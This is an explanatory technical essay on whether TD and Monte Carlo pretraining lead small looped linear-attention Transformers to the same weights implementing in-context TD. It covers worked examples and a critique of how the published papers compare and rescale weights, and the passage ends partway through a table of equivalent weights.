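# Do different pretraining objectives lead to the same weights, and would that make the learned algorithm unique?

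## The question, and a small model in which it can be tested

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called its weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time, often many thousands of times. The trained network is the same function with the final weights. The pretraining objective determines the direction of each change. For a language model, the objective is usually to predict the next word of a text accurately. For other networks, it may be to maximise the reward an agent collects or the accuracy of some estimate.

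Two networks of the same design have weights in the same positions, so a researcher can train them on different objectives and compare the results weight by weight. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) did this in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* with small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained some to predict long-term reward by temporal-difference learning and others by Monte Carlo, two standard methods for that job. The final weights looked alike, and they speculated that "the weights converge to the same place". If they are right, the next question is whether the learned algorithm is the only one training could have found.

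That conclusion raises several questions. One is whether the weights really agree. Answering it requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of weights, and some idea of how far apart two runs on the same objective would land. Another is why the weights would agree. Both objectives might have their optimum at the same weights. But the network's design might also constrain training so much that almost any sensible objective would lead there, or the runs might share some detail unrelated to the objectives, such as their starting weights.

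If different pretraining objectives led to the same weights, the resulting networks would perform identical computations. That would not show that the algorithm is unique, because other weights or another algorithm might also have done the job. Different weights can also implement the same algorithm. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) studies a related method for choosing actions and describes a smooth surface of weight settings that all carry out the same update.

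### Losses, minimisers and seeds

Most objectives take the form of a loss, a single number that is low when the network does well. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses a typical one. A Transformer receives a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to each symbol that might come next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next symbol, averaged over positions and over many random sequences. Before averaging, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.5 gives 0.69. At each step, the training program takes a batch of 128 sequences, computes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss on them, and makes roughly that change.

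A parameter configuration, usually written θ, is one complete setting of the weights. A configuration is a global minimiser if the loss takes its lowest possible value there, and there may be many of them. For example, a toy network with two weights a and b and the loss (ab − 1)² has zero loss at a = b = 1, at a = 2, b = ½, and at every other pair whose product is 1. Successful training will end on one of these pairs, and which one depends on the starting weights. These are chosen at random, as is the order of the training data. The seed is the number that fixes such random choices, so rerunning the program with the same seed can give the same result.

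In-context learning is improvement at a task after pretraining, while the network's weights stay fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the version in which the network controls or advises an agent. The network's input includes the context, a record of what has happened so far in a new task, and performance improves as this record grows. The usual hypothesis is that the forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output, carries out a learning algorithm that the network acquired through training rather than from a programmer. This is the "learned algorithm" whose uniqueness is in question.

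### Two ways to learn a value

Consider an agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Once the policy is fixed, the actions drop out of the picture, and what remains is a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and a reward for each state. The value of a state s is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

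v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], starting from s.

Policy evaluation means estimating v for a fixed policy. Control, the harder task of finding a good policy, builds on it because an agent that knows the values under one policy can compute a better one.

An example needs only two states, A and B. From either one, the agent moves to A or B with probability ½ each. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The true values are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. These values are consistent because the next state is worth (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average, discounting halves this to 0.5, and adding the immediate reward gives 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B.

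Monte Carlo (MC) and temporal-difference learning (TD) both keep an estimate v̂ that depends on adjustable weights w. After a visit to a state S, both move the estimate towards a target:

MC: w ← w + α [G − v̂(S)] ∇v̂(S)

TD: w ← w + α [R + γv̂(S′) − v̂(S)] ∇v̂(S)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇v̂(S) is the direction of change in w that raises the estimate at S fastest. G is the discounted sum of all the rewards that followed the visit, while R and S′ are the next reward and the next state. The two rules differ only in their target. The MC target is G, which is known only after all those rewards have arrived. The TD target combines R with the current estimate of the later rewards, which is called bootstrapping. The bracket in the TD rule, target minus estimate, is the TD error.

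In the two-state chain, the MC targets for A are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and average 1.5 from the first visit onwards. The TD targets depend on how accurate the current estimates are. If all estimates start at zero, the first target for A is 1, which is too low. Once the estimates are exact, the target is 1.75 when the next state is A and 1.25 when it is B, so it also averages 1.5.

TD's update rule treats the target as a fixed number, although the target contains v̂(S′), which depends on the same weights. Its steps are therefore not simply downhill steps on a loss, and Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, classify TD as a semi-gradient method rather than gradient descent. Differentiating through the target as well gives a different method, residual gradient. To define a minimiser for TD anyway,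 Wang, Chandra and Zhang use the norm of the expected update (NEU) loss, which measures the size of the average training step.

### Linear attention, and a prompt that holds a task

In the experiment, a Transformer outputs the estimate v̂, and the two rules adjust its weights θ. TD can therefore appear as the training rule that changes θ, and also as a procedure that the forward pass runs on the context while θ stays fixed. MC training replaces TD only as the training rule. Training still determines what the network does with its context.

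The Transformer's input, or prompt, is a matrix Z₀ with one column for each observed transition and a last column for the query, the state whose value we want to know. Each state has a feature vector φ, a list of d numbers that describes it. In the table below, φᵢ describes the state the agent left in transition i, and φ′ᵢ describes the state it entered.

| Rows of the prompt | Transition 1 | … | Transition n | Query |
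|---|---|---|---|---|
| State features (d rows) | φ₁ | … | φₙ | φ(s) |
| Discounted next features (d rows) | γφ′₁ | … | γφ′ₙ | 0 |
| Reward (1 row) | R₁ | … | Rₙ | 0 |

The zero in the bottom right-hand corner is the cell in which the answer will build up. Each layer of the network changes the matrix by the rule

Zₗ₊₁ = Zₗ + P Zₗ M (Zₗᵀ Q Zₗ),

where P and Q are square matrices with 2d + 1 rows. Their entries are the trainable weights.

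The product ZᵀQZ is a table of scores, one for every ordered pair of columns. The score for columns i and j sets how much column i counts in the update of column j, and column i of PZ is what column i contributes. To update column j, the layer multiplies each column's contribution by its score, sums the results, and adds the sum to column j.

The mask M, which sits between the two, is a fixed diagonal matrix with a 1 for every context column and a 0 for the query. The 0 cancels the query column's contribution, so the context can affect the query's answer, but the query cannot affect the context or itself.

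Linear attention differs from standard attention only in leaving out the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to 1. The Transformer that Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained is also looped, meaning that all its layers share one P and one Q, so each added layer repeats the same operation.

### Why the TD weights perform TD

One particular choice of the two matrices turns the layer into a TD step. Written in blocks that match the three groups of rows in the prompt, with I for the identity matrix, the TD weights are:

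```
          ⎡ 0  0  0 ⎤              ⎡ −I  I  0 ⎤
P^TD  =   ⎢ 0  0  0 ⎥     Q^TD  =  ⎢  0  0  0 ⎥
          ⎣ 0  0  1 ⎦              ⎣  0  0  0 ⎦
```

They are repeated in every layer and together form the configuration θ^TD. Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that with these weights each layer performs exactly one step of batch TD, which adds up the TD corrections over all transitions in the context before updating the value estimate. Their proof follows the bottom row through a layer.

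P^TD has a single nonzero entry, so it discards the features and keeps only each column's bottom number, which goes back into the bottom row. The feature rows therefore never change, whatever the depth. We write yᵢ for the bottom number of context column i, which starts as the reward Rᵢ.

Q^TD turns column j into the difference γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ, so the score of column i for column j is the inner product φᵢ · (γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ). The query column has zeros in place of the next features, so the score of column i for the query column is −φᵢ · φ(s).

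Now introduce a vector w, with w₀ = 0, that grows at each layer by the sum of all the products yᵢφᵢ. A layer adds yᵢ times the score, summed over i, to every bottom entry. For context column j this comes to (wₗ₊₁ − wₗ) · (γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ), and for the query to −(wₗ₊₁ − wₗ) · φ(s). Summing these additions over the layers so far gives the content of the bottom row after l layers:

- in context column j: yⱼ = Rⱼ + γwₗ · φ′ⱼ − wₗ · φⱼ
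- in the query column: −wₗ · φ(s)

The first expression is the TD error of transition j under the value estimate v̂(s) = w · φ(s). So the row that held the rewards at the start holds TD errors from then on, and the rule by which w grows becomes

wₗ₊₁ = wₗ + Σᵢ (Rᵢ + γwₗ · φ′ᵢ − wₗ · φᵢ) φᵢ,

which is the TD update for a linear estimate, with step size 1 and summed over the context. The network's output is the bottom right-hand cell with its sign reversed, wₗ · φ(s), the current estimate of the query's value. No part of the network stores w. It is a vector that a reader of the proof introduces to describe what the bottom row is doing.

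The step size can vary too. Wang, Blaser and colleagues divide the added term by n so that the step does not grow with the length of the context. They also allow Q to contain −Cᵀ and Cᵀ, for any matrix C, in place of −I and I. With C = αI, the layer takes TD steps of size α. With a general C, it performs preconditioned TD, which multiplies the correction by C before adding it to w.

The two-state chain gives a numerical example of the mechanism. The context follows the form that Wang, Chandra and Zhang used for their training and proofs. It has one column for each state instead of sampled transitions, and the next features are averages over the possible next states. The features are one-hot, with A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), so the two entries of w are the estimated values of A and B. The average next state is (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by the discount gives (0.25, 0.25).

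| Rows of the prompt | A | B | Query (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Discounted next features | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0) |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer, only column A contributes, with its reward of 1. Its score for itself is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, its score for column B is 0.25, and its score for the query is −1. The bottom row changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.25, 0.25, −1), and the output is 1. In the second layer, both columns contribute 0.25. The query cell falls by another 0.25 to −1.25, and the output is 1.25. A query about B works the same way.

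| After layer | Bottom row, context columns | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.125, 0.125) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.0625, 0.0625) | 1.375 | 0.375 |
| limit | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each entry in the context part of the bottom row is the amount the next layer will add to that state's estimate. After the first layer, each layer halves the remaining error.

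The same pattern holds for any number of states. Write T for the matrix of transition probabilities and r for the vector of rewards. With one-hot features and one column per state, the old estimate cancels out of the update, leaving wₗ₊₁ = r + γTwₗ. After l layers the estimate is therefore r + γTr + … + (γT)ˡ⁻¹r. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same sum, with probabilities and rewards estimated from observed transitions. As the number of layers grows, the sum approaches (I − γT)⁻¹r, the exact value function, and the error shrinks at least as fast as γˡ. A network with θ^TD and enough layers therefore evaluates any policy whose chain appears in the prompt.

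A given pair of matrices amounts to TD only in combination with a given mask and prompt layout. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also proved that the same P^TD and Q^TD perform a different algorithm, TD(λ), if the mask contains powers of λ below its diagonal. At λ = 1, TD(λ) is equivalent to Monte Carlo. The prompt layout matters too. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) use a prompt that stores w explicitly in its own columns, and their matrices for batch TD have nonzero blocks in quite different places. The experiment with the two objectives holds the mask and prompt layout fixed, so comparing weights there also compares algorithms.

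### Why so small a model

For the two-state chain, P and Q have only 25 entries each. The configuration that performs TD is known in advance, so a researcher can compare the trained matrices with it entry by entry. Other algorithms have different patterns of weights. Residual gradient, for example, uses the same P and the same top row of blocks in Q, but has I and −I in the second row of blocks, where the TD weights have zeros. The Transformer can implement either method, and the training rule of Wang, Blaser and colleagues only pushes the output towards good value estimates, without requiring either one. Zeros in those blocks of the trained Q would therefore be evidence that the network uses TD rather than residual gradient.

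The weights of a large language model cannot be read this way. There are billions of them, they differ from layer to layer and interact through nonlinear functions, and nobody can write down beforehand which weights next-word prediction should produce. We could compare two such models by their behaviour or by statistics of their weights, but even if these matched, we would have no proof of what the weights compute.

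The small model has this advantage because it is simplified. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) uses linear attention "for theoretical tractability", and the other constructions here use it for much the same reason. Building the prompt with averaged next features also requires knowing the transition probabilities, which an agent in a new environment normally does not know. The whole setting is policy evaluation, so the network never has to choose an action.

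*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since narrowed part of the gap. It keeps the standard softmax and constructs weights with which each layer performs a modified TD step, which blends the TD errors of different states according to how similar their features are. The guarantee that the estimates converge as layers are added requires more than (1 + γ)/2 of the softmax weight to fall on transitions out of the state being updated. That is more than 95 percent at a discount factor of 0.9, the value Wang, Chandra and Zhang used in their experiments.

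## What training with two objectives produced

Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained their looped Transformers on thousands of small, randomly generated tasks. Each task is a version of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. The states are arranged in a row, and the agent moves one or two places forward from most of them. The second-to-last state always leads to the last, from which the agent jumps to a random state. Every task has this layout, but with new transition probabilities and a new reward between −1 and 1 for each state. Tasks practically never repeat, so a network cannot do well by memorising one value function.

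In the main runs, the chain has five states and the discount factor is 0.9. The prompt has the form of the two-state example above, with one column per state and exact averages for the next features. It therefore has 11 rows, and P and Q have 121 entries each. The network applies the same P and Q in each of its 30 layers. The authors chose this depth because it gave consistent results without numerical instability, though the proofs in the same paper concern networks of unlimited depth. With the TD weights, 30 layers leave an error of at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, of the largest value in the task.

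Each run updates the weights once per task for 20,000 tasks. For each task, the program simulates a walk through the new chain and uses 64 of the visited states as queries. The network estimates each queried state's value from the prompt, and the program computes the TD or MC correction. For TD, the next reward and next state come from the same walk. For MC, the program starts a separate 200-step walk from each queried state and adds up the discounted rewards. Stopping at 200 steps makes almost no difference, because 0.9²⁰⁰ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

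The average correction then goes to Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Training used a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, which would have pulled all weights slightly towards zero. Both objectives used the same network, prompt, task distribution and optimiser settings, and each version ran with 20 seeds. Because of the extra walks, the MC runs took about 15 hours on a machine with 150 processor cores, compared with 50 minutes for TD.

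### What the trained matrices show

The authors show the trained P and Q for each objective as a pair of pictures, averaged over the 20 runs and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Both pairs have the pattern of θ^TD. P has one strong entry in the bottom right-hand corner, and Q has a negative diagonal in its top left block and a positive one in the block beside it. The remaining entries contain only what the authors call "mild noise". That includes the second row of blocks in Q, so neither objective led to residual gradient.

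In its results section, the paper notes that even the noise patterns look very similar under the two objectives and adds: "we speculate that the weights converge to the same place". Its conclusion states this as a finding: "both pretraining schemes produce the same final parameter".

The figures support the cautious version better, because averages can look alike even when the individual runs are scattered, and rescaling hides any difference in overall size. Neither the main text nor the appendices give a numerical distance between the TD and MC weights. They also don't give the distance between two runs on the same objective, which would be the natural baseline.

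The paper also does not give the starting weights or specify whether the TD and MC runs shared seeds. Shared seeds alone could make the noise look alike.

They also do not state whether every entry of P and Q was free to change. They took most of their settings from earlier experiments by Wang, Blaser and colleagues, who started from small random values and trained every entry. But the proofs in the newer paper cover a restricted network. For five states, only 110 of its 242 entries can vary, and the rest are fixed at their θ^TD values. If the training runs used the same restriction, more than half of the agreement would have been built in. The blocks of Q that distinguish TD from residual gradient would still have been free to change, so the evidence from those blocks does not depend on whether the restriction was used.

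### Other depths, chains and environments

Wang, Chandra and Zhang repeated the comparison in six more settings, again with 20 runs per objective, and the TD pattern appeared every time. Three of the settings changed the depth, to 5, 10 and 60 layers. The five-layer result is the most surprising, because at that depth the TD weights can leave an error of up to 59 percent of the largest value, so a network might gain from taking larger steps than θ^TD does. The rescaled pictures would not show larger steps.

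Two settings changed the number of states, one to 3 and the other to 10. This also changed the length of the training context, which has one column per state. The matrices changed size too. P and Q together have 98 entries with 3 states and 882 with 10.

The last setting replaced Boyan's chain with an environment called Loop, whose states form a ring. Each state can lead to the next, and further links are added at random. The networks trained on Loop then had to estimate values on Boyan's chains. Their error still fell as the context grew, so they had learned something more general than the structure of their training tasks.

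The other settings included the same test of context length. Each trained network in the main runs estimated state values on ten new chains, and the squared error of these estimates gave more weight to states that the chain visits often. The contexts consisted of sampled transitions, as an agent would observe them, instead of exact averages. They ranged from 5 to 100 transitions, although the networks had seen only five columns in training. Longer contexts gave lower errors after both TD and MC training.

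This result shows that the networks use their context to evaluate a policy, even with a kind of input they were not trained on. It does not show which method they use, since other ways of estimating values also improve with more data. The evidence for TD in particular comes from the weights.

### Why the Monte Carlo runs matter

The paper's strongest point is about algorithm distillation, in which researchers record how an existing reinforcement learning algorithm improves over time and train a network to predict the algorithm's actions. It is not surprising if the network then behaves like the algorithm, because it was trained on examples of that behaviour.

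Networks trained by TD and networks trained by MC both ended with weights that perform TD on the context. TD training targets contain the network's own estimates, which might favour weights that build one estimate from another in the forward pass. That cannot explain the MC runs, whose targets contain no estimates. Wang, Chandra and Zhang conclude that the network does not merely imitate its training algorithm.

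The argument is convincing as far as copying goes, but it is less clear that the MC-trained networks could have copied their training rule. To run Monte Carlo on its context, a network would need to add up the rewards that followed each visit to a state, in order. The training prompt has no such sequence. It contains every state once, and the attention rule gives the same answer for any order of the context columns. The prompt does contain each state's reward and average successor, which are the quantities that a TD step combines.

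The prompt and the attention rule may therefore explain much of why both objectives led to TD. The absence of residual gradient is more informative than the absence of Monte Carlo, because residual gradient needs only the same prompt and layers.

### Runs with TD training alone

Three related papers trained similar networks, but with TD as the only training rule. They show how much the TD weights depend on the depth of the network, the variety of the tasks and the type of attention, but not whether two objectives lead to the same weights. The evidence is not fully independent, since Shangtong Zhang is an author of all four papers.

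| Main runs of | Training rule | Attention | Layers | Tasks per run | Seeds | Trainable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chandra and Zhang | TD and MC | linear | 30, shared | 20,000 | 20 | not stated |
| Wang, Blaser and colleagues | TD | linear | 3, shared | 4,000 | 30 | all |
| Xie, Chandra and colleagues | TD | linear | 1, applied 16 times | 5,000 | 10 | all |
| Xie, Chen and colleagues | TD | softmax | 3, shared | 3,000 | 5 | some |

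Wang, Blaser and colleagues gave their networks a harder version of the problem. Their chains had ten states, each with four random numbers as features, which changed from task to task. The context was 30 sampled transitions instead of exact averages. Although every entry of P and Q could change, the TD pattern still appeared. The corner entry of P grew while the rest of the matrix stayed close to zero, and the two diagonals in Q developed with opposite signs.

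The authors also varied the depth. Networks with two, three or four shared layers all ended with the TD pattern, and the match improved as they added layers. One-layer networks ended somewhere else:

```
  2, 3 or 4 layers        1 layer

  ⎡ −I  I  0 ⎤            ⎡ −I  0  0 ⎤
  ⎢  0  0  0 ⎥            ⎢  0  0  0 ⎥
  ⎣  0  0  0 ⎦            ⎣  0  0  0 ⎦
```

These are the patterns in Q, up to scale. The one-layer networks lack the positive diagonal because that block of Q cannot affect their answer. The block multiplies the next-state features of the column that the layer is updating, and those features are zero in the query column. It changes the bottom row of the context columns, but that would matter only if another layer followed.

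The block therefore has no effect on the output of a one-layer network, so the training signal does not change it. It keeps its small starting values, apart from a slight change due to the weight decay used in these runs. Both versions of Q perform the same single TD step and give the same answer to every prompt of this form, so the one-layer runs learned the same algorithm with different weights.

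Something similar happened when each layer had its own P and Q. In a three-layer network, the first layer came close to the TD weights, but the positive diagonal in Q faded in the later layers. The authors speculate that the layers take on slightly different roles. In the last layer, the explanation for the one-layer case applies again, because no later layer uses the updated context columns. Even so, after a few hundred training tasks, the network's value estimates closely matched those of batch TD.

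### How varied the tasks must be

Wang, Blaser and colleagues report that the TD weights appeared only when the tasks were "difficult" enough. They did not observe these weights when all tasks shared the same features, or the same starting distribution and transition probabilities.

A plausible reason for the result with fixed transition probabilities is that the network could reuse the same matrix in every task. The exact values are (I − γT)⁻¹r, and (I − γT)⁻¹ stays the same if T never changes. The network could store information about this matrix in its weights and apply it to the rewards, without working out from the context how the states are connected. This shortcut doesn't work when the transition probabilities vary randomly between tasks.

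The case of fixed features is harder to explain because the later experiment with two objectives seems to contradict it. In that experiment, Wang, Chandra and Zhang used the same one-hot features in every task with a given number of states, and the TD weights still appeared, so fixed features do not always prevent them. The two experiments differ in other ways, including network depth and the use of exact averages in the prompt, and the published runs do not show which difference matters.

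The environment seems to matter less. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also built tasks from CartPole, a simulation of a pole on a moving cart. They varied gravity, the masses and the length of the pole, and drew the features and rewards at random. The agent pushed the cart left or right with fixed probabilities, and the network only had to predict the resulting values. After training on 10,000 tasks with contexts of 250 transitions, the weights averaged over 30 seeds again had the TD pattern, with some noise.

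The type of network matters more. A recurrent network, which reads the columns of the prompt one after another and updates an internal state, was also trained with TD. Its error fell over the first 1,000 tasks and then stayed low. In tests with contexts of different lengths, however, its error rose as the context grew, while the Transformers' error fell. The paper also proves that a linear recurrent network cannot perform TD, because it only adds up weighted inputs and never multiplies one column by another. TD training alone is therefore not enough to produce a network that performs TD.

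### Chain of thought and softmax attention

The 2026 experiments by Xie, Chandra and colleagues changed how the network computes by using chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results and uses them as further input. Their network has a single layer of linear attention. After each pass, the program appends the newest output column to the prompt and runs the layer again, 16 times in all. Each added column contains an updated w.

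Training could change every entry of P and Q, but over 5,000 chains only the blocks that this version of TD needs grew large. Training can therefore reach the same algorithm with a different pattern of weights when the prompt layout changes.

Softmax attention is a harder case. Wang, Blaser and colleagues had already trained a three-layer softmax Transformer, but they compared only its outputs with those of linear TD. The two methods gave similar value estimates but responded differently to small changes in the query's features, except in tasks where the true values were linear in the features. This comparison is evidence of similar behaviour and does not show what the weights compute.

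Xie, Chen and colleagues compared the trained weights with their own construction for softmax attention. One matrix gave positive weight to the reward and the discounted next value and negative weight to the current value, matching the signs of those terms in the TD error. The other matrix became nearly diagonal, so each state attended mostly to transitions from the same state. The TD error signs appeared only once attention had become concentrated enough.

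Two choices make this result weaker than the ones for linear attention. The researchers fixed many entries at zero to stop the network from overwriting the features and rewards in its prompt, so with four features per state, only 30 of the 98 entries could change. In a further experiment, they freed some of these entries and still found the pattern. But to speed up training, they also directed 68 to 80 percent of each column's attention to the column itself, which favours a diagonal pattern.

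The other choice was which training step to take the weights from. The authors scored the weights throughout each run for their resemblance to the constructed solution and published the matrices from the best-scoring step, not from the end of training. The matrices therefore show how close the networks came to that solution at some point, but not whether training converged to it.

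## When two sets of weights count as the same, and what noise can show

The published pictures of the TD and MC matrices look alike, but "the same weights" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, all the numbers are equal. In a looser sense, the weights can differ by a symmetry, which is a change of weights that leaves the output unchanged on every input. In a third sense, the outputs only have to be equal on the inputs that training can supply. Finally, two networks can run the same algorithm even though their outputs differ, for example because one takes smaller steps.

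Small changes to the TD weights give an example of each.

| Kind of sameness | Example | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | two copies of θ^TD | nothing |
| Equal up to a symmetry | θ^TD, and a copy with P doubled and Q halved | the numbers |
| Equal outputs on training inputs | a one-layer θ^TD, with and without the positive diagonal in Q | outputs on prompts of another form |
| Equal algorithm | θ^TD, and a copy with only Q halved | the step size, and so the outputs |

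Equal outputs do not guarantee an equal algorithm either. Suppose the one-layer pattern, with only the negative diagonal in Q, is repeated over many layers. Following the bottom row of the prompt as before gives the rule

w ← w + Σᵢ (Rᵢ − w · φᵢ) φᵢ,

which is gradient descent for predicting the immediate reward. From w = 0, one step of this rule and one step of TD both give ΣRᵢφᵢ. A one-layer network with this pattern therefore fits either description. With more layers the two rules separate. In the two-state chain, the reward rule leaves the output for A at 1, while TD moves it towards 1.5.

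Wang, Blaser and colleagues compared weights by plotting the matrices, and used three measures of how closely a trained network's outputs match those of batch TD. The first is the squared difference between the two value functions. The second is the cosine between TD's w and the weights of a linear value function fitted to the network's outputs. The third is the cosine between the two methods' responses to small changes in the query's features. Cosines ignore overall size, so only the first measure fully reflects a difference in scale. For linear attention, they regard the match between individual weights as "the most definite evidence" and the output measures as auxiliary.

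### Scale and sign

P and Q affect a layer only through a product, P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z). Multiplying P by any nonzero number a and dividing Q by a therefore changes nothing:

(aP) Z M (Zᵀ (Q/a) Z) = P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z).

A network whose P has a corner entry of 10 and whose Q has diagonals of −0.1 and 0.1 computes the same function as θ^TD. The number a can also be negative, so (−P, −Q) computes the same function as (P, Q). A looped Transformer has one such free number, and a Transformer with separate matrices for each layer has one per layer.

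Both signs occur in practice. Wang, Blaser and colleagues sometimes saw P and Q converge together to −P^TD and −Q^TD, and Xie, Chandra and colleagues note that training with different seeds may produce different signs.

This matters for any average over seeds. Suppose that 12 of 20 runs end with one sign and 8 with the other. The TD pattern in the average is then only a fifth of the size it would be if all the signs matched, while independent noise is just as large. Rescaling the picture to a maximum of 1 multiplies both by five, so the noise looks five times as strong. With an even split, the pattern disappears entirely. Differences in scale distort the average less. A run with a doubled P and a halved Q counts twice as much as it should in the average of P and half as much as it should in the average of Q.

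The clean averages in Wang, Chandra and Zhang therefore suggest that their runs agreed on the sign or that they aligned the runs before averaging. They may also have trained the restricted network from their proofs, which fixes the corner of P at 1 and so leaves no freedom of scale or sign.

Other kinds of attention have other symmetries. Standard attention trains two matrices, W_k and W_q, whose product W_kᵀW_q takes the place of Q. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_k by GW_k and W_q by (G⁻¹)ᵀW_q leaves the product unchanged. Training Q directly avoids this ambiguity. With softmax, rescaling P can't compensate for rescaling Q, because halving the scores changes the proportions that softmax produces. In larger networks, reordering the internal units along with their weights also leaves the output unchanged, which matters when researchers compare language models.

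### What the rescaled pictures leave out

Let p be the corner entry of P, and let −q and q be the diagonal entries in the two upper blocks of Q. The network then takes TD steps of size α = pq, divided by n in some versions. Scale symmetry changes p and q but not their product. Dividing each matrix by its own largest entry, however, sets both p and q to 1 and loses the step size.

In the two-state chain, this loss can hide large differences. After three layers, θ^TD gives outputs of 1.375 for A and 0.375 for B. Halving Q gives a step size of 0.5 and outputs of about 1.02 and 0.14. If Q is 2.5 times as large, the estimates diverge. The estimated difference between A and B, whose true value is 1, goes from 2.5 to −1.25 to 4.375 over the first three layers, and its error grows by half with each layer. All three networks produce the same rescaled picture. Training would move away from the divergent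 one, but smaller differences in step size could easily remain.

The three papers with linear attention describe their pictures as follows.

| Paper | Sign | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Blaser and colleagues | flip both matrices when both come out negated | divide each matrix by its largest absolute entry |
| Wang, Chandra and Zhang | no information | bring entries into the range from −1 to 1 |
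| Xie, Chandra and colleagues | make the reward entry of Q positive before averaging | divide each matrix by its largest absolute entry |

None of them says whether the rescaling came before or after the averaging. The step size is missing from all three sets of pictures.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues give a good reason for rescaling: they wanted to know whether the network performs TD, and a network with another step size still does. But for a claim that two objectives lead to the same weights, the step size must match too. The researchers also needed a step size to compare outputs, because batch TD gives no definite prediction without one. They trained a network with the TD pattern built in and the step size α as its only adjustable number, then used the value at which α settled.

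A different normalisation would avoid the problem. For each run, a researcher can divide P by its corner entry p, sign included, and multiply Q by p. The corner becomes 1, and the diagonals of Q become −α and α. This removes the arbitrary scale and sign without changing the network's output. The researcher can then average the runs.

### Directions that no training prompt tests

The prompt creates another ambiguity, which none of the papers works out. The new calculation below uses only the prompt and layer from Wang, Chandra and Zhang.

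With n states and one-hot features, each context column begins with n entries that sum to 1. The next n entries are the transition probabilities times γ, so they sum to γ. Write x for these 2n entries together, and define the vector

z = (−γ, …, −γ, 1, …, 1),

with n entries of each kind. Then z · x = −γ + γ = 0 for every context column of every task.

Let A be the upper left block of Q, with 2n rows and 2n columns. The score of context column i for column j is xᵢᵀAxⱼ. Replacing A by A + zbᵀ, for any vector b, adds (xᵢ · z)(b · xⱼ) to this score. The first factor is zero, so the score stays the same. The query column's product with z is −γ, but the mask discards that column's contribution.

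The same argument applies to P, whose bottom row determines what each context column contributes. Adding a multiple of z to the first 2n entries of that row leaves every contribution unchanged. All of this holds in every layer, because the TD weights never alter the feature rows.

The vector b has 2n entries, and the multiple of z in P is one more free number. With five states, that makes 11 flat directions among the 110 adjustable entries of the restricted network. If all 242 entries can vary, there are at least 23 flat directions. Multiples of z can then go into every row of P and into one more column of Q, which brings the count to 22, and the scale symmetry adds one more.

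In the two-state chain, adding z changes four weights, some by as much as the largest entry of Q, but the network gives the same answers. Since γ = 0.5, z = (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 1). The first column of A is (−1, 0, 0, 0) under the TD weights, and adding z turns it into (−1.5, −0.5, 1, 1). This column determines the scores for a query about A. The score of column A was −1 and is now −1.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = −1. The score of column B was 0 and is now −0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.

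These are flat directions rather than symmetries, because the change would affect the output on other prompts. If the same chain had a discount factor of 0.8, the two scores would be −0.7 and 0.3, and the first layer would output 0.7 for A instead of 1. But the original experiment's tests with longer contexts would not detect the change. They used sampled transitions, but kept the one-hot features and the discount factor of 0.9, so z · x was zero there too.

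Flat directions also affect how to read the blocks that distinguish TD from residual gradient. In the example, two entries of 1 appeared in the lower left block, where the TD weights have zeros and residual gradient has a diagonal of ones. A nonzero entry there is therefore compatible with TD and doesn't prove residual gradient. The difference between a diagonal entry and the other entries of the same column within a block is more reliable, because adding a multiple of z shifts them all equally. Residual gradient would still produce a diagonal in the lower blocks, and Wang, Chandra and Zhang report none.

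### Why training may settle away from the exact TD weights

The appendix of Wang, Chandra and Zhang gives formulas for the gradient with respect to A, and in every term the leftmost factor is the matrix of context columns. Each column of the gradient is therefore a combination of context columns and has a zero product with z. As a result, plain gradient steps leave the product of z with each column of A at its initial value, in both TD and MC training.

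If training starts from small random weights, these products start small and stay small. In θ^TD they equal γ for the columns in the left half of A and −γ for those in the right half, so plain gradient descent from near zero cannot reach θ^TD itself. If it learns to give the same outputs, it must use other weights, and the natural candidate is θ^TD with its z component removed. For five states and γ = 0.9, that gives the following matrix.

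| Part of Q | TD weights | Equivalent weights with no z component |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left block, diagonal | −1 | −0.91 |
| Upper left block, other entries | 0 | 0.09 |
| Upper right block, diagonal | 1 | 0.91 |
| Upper right block, other entries | 0 | −0.09 |
| Lower left block, all entries | 0 | −0.10 |
| Lower right block, all entries | 0 | 0.10 |

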